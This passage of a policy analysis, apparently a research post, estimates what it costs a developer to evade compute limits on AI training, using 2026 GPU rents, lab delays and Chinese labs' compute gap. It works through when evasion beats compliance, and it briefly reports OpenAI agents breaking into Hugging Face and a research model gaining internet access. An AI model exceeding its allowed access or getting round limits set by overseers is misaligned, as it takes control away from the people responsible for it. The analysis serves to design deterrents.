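The rental market gives the best public evidence on what AI chips lose or earn during a longer run. In the summer of 2023, an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, includes the firm's price history. Its composite index combines prices from across the cloud market. The contract prices are the middle half of those from the firm's surveys.

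| Period | H100 composite index, per hour | One-year H100 contracts, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The turn in prices is clearest in the contract column, where the midpoint rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, or 38 percent in five months. The composite index hardly moved, probably because companies that rent out chips by the hour seldom change their list prices. When demand rises, they run out of chips before they raise prices, and by February they had none left.

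Most observers had expected prices to fall, since the newer Blackwell chips do the same work for much less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to AI agents, image and video generation, and the growing use of open models. Higher memory prices also made new servers so expensive that some operators postponed their orders. AI labs renewed their contracts for old H100s, in some cases at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

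Even the A100, which went on the market in 2020, rented for 20 percent more per hour in September 2026 than in March, according to *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* by Ornn, a company that runs price indexes for computing power. Over the same months, the share of listed A100s that were rented out rose from 74 to 90 percent, although providers had listed more of them.

This recovery undercuts a more pessimistic account from the previous winter, when H100s rented for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35. Replying to Nvidia in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar wrote that rents had fallen to little more than running costs. But Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data centre space, so a rent of $1.35 still left a wide margin. Rents do fall over the longer term as chips become obsolete. The A100 rented for $4.10 an hour when Amazon's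 cloud first offered it in 2020 and for between $1.02 and $1.58 in September 2026, a fall of about 18 percent a year. At that rate, a chip's rent drops by about 9 percent in six months.

Current hourly rental prices for an H100 vary by source. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, reported a rate of $3.28 on September 7, up from $2.69 a month before. A week later, the SemiAnalysis index stood at $2.75. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-October transactions averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

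### What the run costs at these rents

A rent of $2.88 an hour is towards the lower end of that range. At that price, the example run's 216 million chip-hours cost about $620 million. With k = 3, the run needs 648 million chip-hours, which cost about $1.9 billion whether the evader uses more chips or trains for longer.

| Rent per chip-hour | Without a limit | With k = 3 | Added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
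| $1.70 (one-year contracts, October 2025) | $0.37 billion | $1.10 billion | $0.73 billion |
| $2.35 (one-year contracts, March 2026) | $0.51 billion | $1.52 billion | $1.02 billion |
| $2.88 | $0.62 billion | $1.87 billion | $1.24 billion |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $0.76 billion | $2.29 billion | $1.52 billion |

An evader that owns its chips gives up this same rent by not leasing them out. At $2.88 per chip-hour, each additional month of training on 100,000 chips costs it about $207 million in lost income. It loses more if the chips would have earned more in its own business than on the rental market.

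The $16 million for broken chips is a little over 1 percent of the $1.24 billion that the limit adds. The fall in the chips' market value adds no cost if the evader would have kept them anyway, because they age just as fast when a customer uses them. In the winter of 2025–26, they didn't lose value in the ordinary sense, since an H100 earned more in March than in October.

Whether $1.24 billion deters an evader depends on how much money the evader has. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend that much on compute in about eleven days.

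### Why chips and time still differ in price

Adding chips and extending the run cost the same only if the evader can get any number of chips for any number of days at one price. In 2026, however, most large providers want a contract of at least a year, so an evader that needs 200,000 more chips for 90 days may have to rent them for 365. At $2.35 per chip per hour, that would cost $4.1 billion. The evader can recover part of this by subletting the chips afterwards, as some tenants did in early 2026. But it first has to find a provider with chips to spare, and by spring customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

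Buying the chips takes more money at the start but may cost less in the end. At $40,000 each, 200,000 H100s cost $8 billion, and running them for 90 days costs about $170 million at $0.40 per chip per hour. After the run, the evader can use the chips for other work or sell them. Before interest, buying is cheaper than waiting if the chips lose less than about 13 percent of their price by the time the evader sells them. If their price fell at the A100's long-term rate, they would lose about 5 percent in 90 days. But the market for used AI chips is thin, as Rajgopal points out, and a seller with 200,000 chips would probably push the price down.

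A longer run avoids these purchases, but it occupies the evader's existing chips for nine months while rental prices change. An owner who had started such a run in October 2025, when a one-year contract paid $1.70 an hour, could have rented the chips out for $2.35 an hour by March.

Rents can also fall during the run, which reduces the evader's loss. In August 2026, Ornn put the six-month price of an H100 at 95 percent of the one-month price, and the one-year price at 86 percent. This implies that rent in the second half of the year averages about 77 percent of the one-month price. If the one-month price is $2.88, the nine-month run costs about $1.7 billion in lost rent instead of $1.9 billion, because rent is lower in the last three months. This estimate is rough at best, since the term prices are themselves analysts' estimates and part of the discount is a reward for committing to a longer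 term. The H100's hourly rent also jumped by a fifth within weeks of the term prices being published.

### When rents fall, or the chips are secret

A general fall in rents would reduce the cost that the limit adds. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70 per chip-hour, the additional 432 million chip-hours would cost about $730 million. If rents fell to running costs, an owner would give up almost nothing by training for longer, and the added cost would be about $170 million.

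A fall in chip rents during the run would also favour waiting over buying, because the last months of a long run would cost less, while an evader that had bought more chips would have to sell them into a falling market. SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep rising but said the arrival of large new Blackwell clusters could change this. Kshirsagar describes how a steeper fall could happen. Where electricity is scarce, an operator earns more by using it for newer chips, and an old chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work earns.

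Whatever the market does, an evader can't openly rent out undeclared chips, because a customer would then know that they exist. If it used declared chips, it would lose about $207 million in rent for every additional month of the run. Using undeclared chips for another month costs about $29 million to run them, plus interest on the money it paid for them. The evader also gives up any other secret work the chips could have done.

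Adding chips is much less attractive for this evader. It would have to spend $8 billion on 200,000 more H100s that it could neither rent out nor openly resell after the run. Running the 100,000 it already has for another six months would cost about $170 million, plus roughly $160 million in interest if the rate is 8 percent a year.

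## Commercial labs with rivals close behind

When a training run takes longer, a company that sells its models pays more rent on its chips and releases the model later. The delay also costs it money, because an AI model earns most of its profit in the few months before rivals match it.

### GPT-5 led for four months

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of such an earning period, reconstructing OpenAI's accounts for the time when GPT-5 was its lead model. That period lasted 127 days, from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.2 on December 11. Revenue was about $6 billion. The computing to run the models cost about $4 billion, roughly half of it for free ChatGPT users. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, a figure Epoch AI revised downwards in March 2026, and salaries, marketing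 and administration used up nearly all of it.

In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research. GPT-5 earned back about 40 percent of that sum, even if computing is the only cost counted. Sevilla and colleagues admit that research can't be cleanly assigned to a single model. Some of the work behind GPT-5 was older, and some of the $5 billion will also benefit its successors. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 together had not earned back their research spending either. By early March 2026, their combined gross profit was about $4 billion and their combined research bill was more than $7 billion.

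OpenAI could have recovered the money by selling GPT-5 for longer, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly, so the owner has to earn what it can before a competitor or successor arrives.

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, wrote *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* in June 2026, while the US government was keeping two of Anthropic's models off the market. Ball argued that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins, and that every week of delay shortens that period. The GPT-5 accounts are consistent with this, though they suggest that the fraction can be well below half.

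Customers' habits help keep each lab's lead short. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google in late 2025 and to Anthropic by the spring of 2026, and OpenAI then quickly narrowed the gap. Several business customers told Axios that they avoid long commitments to one model so they can switch. A late model can therefore win some customers back if it is good enough when it arrives.

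### What a delay takes away

Suppose that rivals match a model on a fixed date, whenever the lab releases it. Every day of delay then comes off the earning period:

share of earnings lost = delay ÷ earning period

A lab that has 127 days to earn before rivals catch up loses 5.5 percent of that period to a one-week delay and a third to a six-week delay. The example evader with k = 3 finishes 180 days late if it adds no chips, so it misses the whole period. If rivals need only three months to catch up, a six-week delay removes nearly half of the period.

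The sum exaggerates the loss because a lab doesn't stop selling while it waits. The $6 billion was OpenAI's revenue from all its products, and older models would still have earned some of it if GPT-5 had been late. Only the profit that depends on having the better model is at risk. OpenAI's monthly revenue was also growing, from a little over $1 billion in July 2025 to about $1.7 billion in December, so a late release would lose the first days, which are worth less than average.

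On the other hand, customers who leave during the delay may not return, and a late model delays its successor if the same chips and researchers are needed for both. New models also tend to come out in clusters. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) lists four, from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic, that appeared between November 12 and 24, 2025. A two-week delay that month could have moved a lab from first to last in the order of release.

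A larger company has more to lose. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion in the spring of 2026. The company had earlier projected a gross margin of about 40 percent. At that margin, it would earn about $1 billion in gross profit a month, nearly five times the monthly rent on 100,000 H100s. Over a 127-day earning period, it would earn about $4 billion.

These figures allow a rough comparison of the costs of delay and of extra chips. With k = 3, a lab that has to lease 200,000 more chips for a full year pays about $2.9 billion more than it would lose in rent by waiting six months. Waiting still costs more if at least about 70 percent of the $4 billion in gross profit depends on having the new model on time, which is a high share for one model. If the lab can sublet the chips after the run, or buy them and resell them at a small loss, waiting costs more even at a much smaller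 share.

### The delays of 2026

Several delays in 2026 show how labs fare when they lose time.

The government imposed the first delay. In June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Anthropic withdrew both models on June 12 and restored them on July 1. Ball's argument applies most directly to this delay because it took finished products off sale.

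In August, OpenAI slowed its own training. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July, and the company had concluded that its unreleased model Astra posed a "Critical" risk under its own safety framework because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The company held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on August 28. Those runs were for later versions of Astra, but the first version, GPT-6 Astra, began reaching customers in early September (Fortune 2026).

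OpenAI stopped again from September 20 to October 1, pausing both training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In the same weeks it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported the decision alongside a wider push to slow down until safety measures catch up. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a better model.

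The longest delay is Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, the main training run. Amodei (2026) announced it on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident forced the decision and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if needed.

The last column shows how much of a 127-day earning period a lab would lose if each delay held up the release, or stopped sales, for its full length.

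| Delay | Days | Share of earning period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training and evaluation, September 20 to October 1 | 11 | 9% |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, August | 14 | 11% |
| Anthropic, withdrawal of two models, June 12 to July 1 | 19 | 15% |
| Anthropic, pretraining, from November | at least 42 | at least 33% |
| Evader with k = 3, a 90-day run and no added chips | 180 | 100% |

### Labs waited and still prospered

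There is little sign that these delays hurt, as they should have if lost weeks were as damaging as Ball suggests. Weeks after its first pause, OpenAI had more demand than it could serve. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing capacity.

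Investors evidently didn't treat the six-week delay as a disaster either. Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record, and the Associated Press put its value at the end of the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but on December 4, four days after Amodei disclosed the delay, they were about 45 percent above that price. Share prices move for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the delay did Anthropic no harm.

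The evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to slow down had unsettled some of their startup customers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also expected the shift towards safety to require sacrifices, but thought keeping public confidence was worth them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

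This record is a serious objection to the idea that delay deters commercial labs, because it shows that they can absorb delays of two to six weeks. But an evader that loses six months misses the whole earning period instead of part of it.

A voluntary pause also leaves the chips free. During the six weeks, Anthropic can use them for experiments, for further training of existing models or for customers. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues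 in the meantime. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. By contrast, an evader whose training run takes three times as long cannot use its chips for other work until the run ends.

The labs also chose most of these delays themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic could pause when they had a strong model on sale and resume if a rival got too far ahead. A developer that evades a technical limit can't choose when it loses the time.

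### Delays that rivals share

Another reply to the objection is that rivals were slowing down too. If a lab and its closest rival both finish two months late, the earning period starts and ends two months later, and neither lab loses any of it. The lab that leads when everyone pauses may even gain, because its current model stays ahead for longer. When Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option of a pause, a short blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), made the point that a pause by competitors is convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would continue.

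The companies have spoken as though a delay hurts a lab more when its rivals don't also slow down. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's control of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while rivals continued. Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading labs all took part and could prove that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American.

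However, the delays of 2026 were not shared in this sense. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Meanwhile, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing for spreading superintelligent AI as widely as possible, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) called close to the opposite case. Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause with staff in September, but Anthropic's six-week delay was also its own decision.

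OpenAI eventually lost 25 days over two pauses, and Anthropic lost at least 61 through a withdrawal and a postponement. But these delays came months apart, and each company went ahead without knowing that the other would follow. The reply is therefore logically sound but explains little of what happened in 2026. Strong demand and the shortness of the delays explain more.

### A release-timing game between two firms

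Qi's paper, which is marked as preliminary, offers a formal model of the choice between releasing early and releasing something better. Two identical firms start work at the same moment, and each picks one release date. A model improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and stops improving once it is out. The firm that releases first takes a fixed share of the market, α, which is more than half, and the other takes the rest. Both firms discount future income at a rate r, so a firm that releases at time t earns

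profit = e^(−rt) × value of the model at t × market share

Each firm would prefer to wait, but each can gain by releasing just before the other. This makes the first release earlier, until releasing first with a poor model is worth no more than releasing second with a good one. In Qi's numerical example, with α = 0.7 and r = 0.1, the first release comes after 0.38 units of time, compared with 2.40 for a firm without a rival.

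Two of the paper's conclusions don't follow from these assumptions. Qi concludes that both firms release at the early date, but by Qi's own argument either could then gain by releasing an instant sooner. In the usual solution to such games, one firm releases early and the other releases a better model later. Qi also concludes that a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it makes firms rush and sell worse models, but a wait that applies to both firms multiplies all their profits by the same factor, so it gives neither a reason to finish sooner.

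Under the game's usual solution, a firm that is delayed alone loses no more than it would if its rival were delayed too. Suppose one firm knows from the start that it will be six months late. It becomes the follower, which is no worse than leading, so it loses only six months' interest, or about 5 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. If both firms are six months late, each loses the same 5 percent. A lone delay does make the rival richer, because the rival no longer has to rush.

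This would weaken the case for delay as a deterrent if AI models kept their value. In the game, a late model faces a smaller market but never goes out of date, because the leader releases one model and never follows it with a better one. GPT-5 was out of date within months, so the game's 5 percent figure is far too low for a real lab. The game is more useful as a warning that the first release isn't always the most profitable.

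### Obeying the rules takes time too

The calculations so far compare a late model with one that arrives on time. But complying with the rules would also delay the developer, so it gains from evasion only if evading is faster than complying.

Amodei's essay proposes a rule to test this against. A developer whose new model is much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to help build the next generation. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

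The wait doesn't stop a company from selling the new model, and its researchers can keep working with older ones. Compliance should therefore delay the next model by 60 to 90 days at most. An evader with k = 3 and a fixed number of chips finishes its 90-day run six months late, three to four months later than if it had complied.

Delays from the rule could add up over several generations of models, but a developer that kept evading it would also lose six months each time. In Lifland's forecasting model, the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. In the median case, the full automation of AI research then comes about two months later than it would without the wait, and AI that can do nearly all office work comes three and a half to five months later. Outcomes vary widely around both medians. Even so, obeying the rule for years would delay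 a developer less than a single slowed run.

For an evader that adds no chips, the dividing line is easy to work out. If the wait lasts W days and the run would normally take L days, evasion is slower than compliance once

k > 1 + W/L

| Length of the wait | k above which evasion saves no time (90-day run) |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.2 |
| 60 days | 1.7 |
| 90 days | 2 |
| 180 days | 3 |
| One year | 5.1 |

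A stricter rule needs a harsher technical limit to enforce it. Lifland would like a longer wait than Amodei proposes, which would slow honest labs more but also make a six-month penalty more tolerable to a dishonest one. Amodei's proposal to let the government block the training of a dangerous model outright raises the same problem. A lab that expects a block has no date on which it could lawfully go ahead, so it may see six months as a small penalty.

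With k = 3 and a 90-day wait, however, an evader that expands its cluster from 100,000 chips to more than 150,000 finishes sooner than if it had obeyed. With 300,000 chips, it finishes on time and gains the full 60 to 90 days on its rivals. The additional chip-hours cost about $1.24 billion if it can rent by the hour. At Anthropic's gross profit of about $1 billion a month, a lead of two to three months could be worth up to $2 billion to $3 billion, if the lab can pass the model off as lawful and sell it. A rich lab that can get the chips may therefore find evasion worthwhile if the compute cost is the only penalty.

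## Chinese labs short of chips and the months they trail

A lab that can't get more chips has to take a compute penalty as lost time or a weaker model. Chinese labs have been close to this position since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. They aren't evading training limits, because the export rules bind companies that sell or rent out chips, and no rule limits what a Chinese lab may train. Even a chip smuggler breaks a trade rule rather than a training limit.

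The Chinese labs' record is still the closest thing to a real test of how a compute shortage delays AI developers, because outsiders can estimate both how much less compute these labs have and how many months behind they are.

### Five to seven times less compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks AI chips through customs records and adds the chips China makes itself. It estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The AI Futures Project puts China's share at about 15 percent, for a ratio of five to one, and expects the shares to hold through 2027. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese firms. It projects a ratio of six or seven to one in 2027 unless Washington enforces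 its controls more strictly.

Individual American and Chinese labs may differ more in computing power than the two countries do. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide it. Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have had slightly more. Judging by Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips, China as a whole had about 2 million, which its labs had to share.

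Estimates for individual training runs vary much more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing startup Moonshot released three months later. GPT-5 took only about four times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, but Grok 4 took about 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 speculative.

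### Six to eight months behind

Epoch AI also combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare when American and Chinese models reached the same level. In data running to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In a typical case, OpenAI's o3 scored almost 147 in April 2025, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November.

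The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, came out level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model from June 2026 matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, so the lag was six months. In hacking ability alone, it was four.

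The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro appeared to be only two months behind. It solved 97 percent of the problems in a public mathematics test, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on an unpublished programming test CAISI built, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78 percent. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen.

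Estimates from the second half of 2026 range more widely. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of web design code, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Analysts told Shen (*Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026) that the gap could shrink to weeks. Yet UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly worse at hacking than the best American ones. In October, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). By December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

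All these figures compare released models. OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in 2026, which shortens the measured lag even if Chinese labs did not speed up.

### Less compute and later releases, but no longer runs

DeepSeek has published the most detail about its training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the main training run used 2,048 H800s for 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Nvidia built the H800 for China as a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the export rules of the time. DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip for handling communication and overlapped data transfers with calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies that the chips averaged about 35 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a normal rate for a large run. That percentage somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because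 much of the run used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek did not make up for scarce chips by training for longer. Its run was shorter than the three months American labs usually take, although the same chips could have delivered five times the compute in nine months. This is one run by one lab, but it fits the earlier result that a compute penalty gives a developer in a fast race no reason to train beyond the usual best length.

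DeepSeek gave up quality. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it had trained with less compute. Other Chinese labs also trained with little compute, even when their models had many parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen3-Max has about a trillion. Parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute because many of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. One Qwen3 model uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time.

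DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to worse model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

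The clearest case of a postponed model is DeepSeek's R2. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company couldn't complete a successful run on them, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. It missed a planned May launch because of these problems and because preparing the data took longer than expected. The chip-related part of the delay came from immature hardware and software, so it is weak evidence of how much delay a shortage of working chips alone would cause.

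Domestic chips also remain scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

### How much delay the compute gap predicts

A compute gap of seven to one sounds much larger than a time gap of seven months. To compare them, suppose that a follower has 1/R of the leader's compute, that both grow at the same rate, and that the follower uses equally good methods. It then has the effective compute that the leader had some months ago, and

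lag = ln(R) ÷ g

where g is the growth rate of the frontier's effective compute. If the follower's methods are instead as old as its lag, better algorithms no longer help it catch up, and g has to be the growth rate of training compute alone. At the rates that Rahman uses for today's race, g is 2.67 in the first case and 1.57 in the second.

| Compute gap (R) | Example | Lag with current methods | Lag with methods as old as the lag |
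|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | US and China, AI Futures Project | 7 months | 12 months |
| 7 | US and China, Epoch AI | 9 months | 15 months |
| 12 | US and China in 2027, strict enforcement | 11 months | 19 months |
| 16 | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 months | 21 months |
| 120 | Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 22 months | 37 months |

With current methods, the compute gap between the two countries predicts a lag of seven to nine months, close to what Epoch AI and CAISI measured. The lag is short mainly because effective compute at the frontier grows quickly, about sixfold in eight months. The prediction is less precise than this agreement suggests, because the pace of algorithmic progress is not well known. If algorithms improve between twofold and tenfold a year, a seven-to-one compute gap predicts a lag of anywhere from six to ten months.

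Individual training runs fit the pattern less well. Given its compute, Kimi K2 Thinking should have trailed GPT-5 by a year, but it trailed by about seven months. It performed as though it had been trained with about three times as much compute. If Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5's compute is roughly right, the inefficiency Liang described in 2024 had become an advantage by the end of 2025.

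### How followers save compute

Part of that advantage comes from rivals' work. In distillation, a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and gets some of the same result without running the experiments behind it. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts cited in the article also credit the labs' own efficiency.

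Published methods also help labs catch up, and sometimes knowing that something works is enough. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its training method.

Chinese labs do use compute efficiently, but American labs do too. OpenAI's downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b, took slightly more compute to train than DeepSeek's R1 and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. A developer in either country can build a fairly strong model with about 1 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4.

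Chinese labs also have more chips than the export rules are meant to allow. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's compute. Some of the smuggling appears as a gap in trade statistics: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The formula implies that losing a third of their compute would set Chinese labs back by less than two months.

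Others rented American chips in data centres outside China, which was legal until the US Commerce Department closed that loophole in November 2026. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to export licences for Nvidia's H200, would widen the 2027 compute gap from sixfold to twelvefold. By the same formula, that would add about three months to the lag.

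### Export controls or less money

Export controls explain only part of the compute gap. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together, these imply a 6.4-fold difference in compute, close to the estimates of the gap between the two countries. The higher price alone would put Chinese companies about two months behind, and the lower spending alone about six.

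Some of the missing money is an effect of the controls, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants will spend less on chips. This split therefore doesn't show that the controls are a weak penalty. Liang's account supports this. But Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they would probably have bought less even without the controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings blamed both causes in testimony in April 2026, and noted that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

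The movement of researchers also makes the lag harder to interpret. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs attract Chinese researchers with higher salaries and access to more compute. If so, a chip shortage also drives researchers away from Chinese labs, and the measured lag includes the effect of losing them.

If a lab can freely buy somewhat worse chips, the penalty may cause no delay. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese labs with access to Nvidia's older Hopper chips could build training clusters as capable as American ones at 50 percent higher cost. It expected the Chinese government to subsidise at least part of the difference.

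### Whether the lag would grow

Labs with a fraction of the chips stay within months of the frontier, and under the formula each doubling of the compute gap adds only about three months. This partly supports the conclusion some readers draw, that penalties on compute hardly matter. But those labs followed a leader whose models they could study and query. If they had to rely on methods as old as their own models, a compute gap of seven to one would, judging by the table, put them 15 months behind instead of nine.

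Anthropic makes a similar argument in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. It believes that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against both evasion of the export controls and distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from such a policy, but the range is plausible. A lab with twelve times less compute would trail by 11 months using current methods and 19 using old ones, so restricting chips alone would fall just short of the range. DeepSeek built R1 even though OpenAI had not published o1's method, which is a reason to doubt that secrecy would keep Chinese labs on old methods. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lower figure of up to nine months under chip controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

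The lag could also grow if serving users takes more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any one training run. A country can usually gather enough chips for a few good models, but it also needs chips to serve millions of users and to run the experiments that lead to the next model. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American labs had ten to a hundred times more compute and put much of it into research. He said that serving customers used up most of Qwen's.

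Releasing a model openly eases the problem, because anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Data centres full of American chips now serve Chinese models (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). Moonshot or DeepSeek can therefore reach users abroad without using its own chips, though it gives up much of the income that would pay for the next training run.

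## A proposed network limit that multiplies the cost of training

Lucid Computing has proposed limiting network traffic during a slowdown in which companies keep serving their existing models but agree not to train larger ones. The limit could multiply the compute that a developer in any country needs for training by several hundred. By comparison, Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier with a fifth to a seventh of America's compute.

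### How the design separates serving from training

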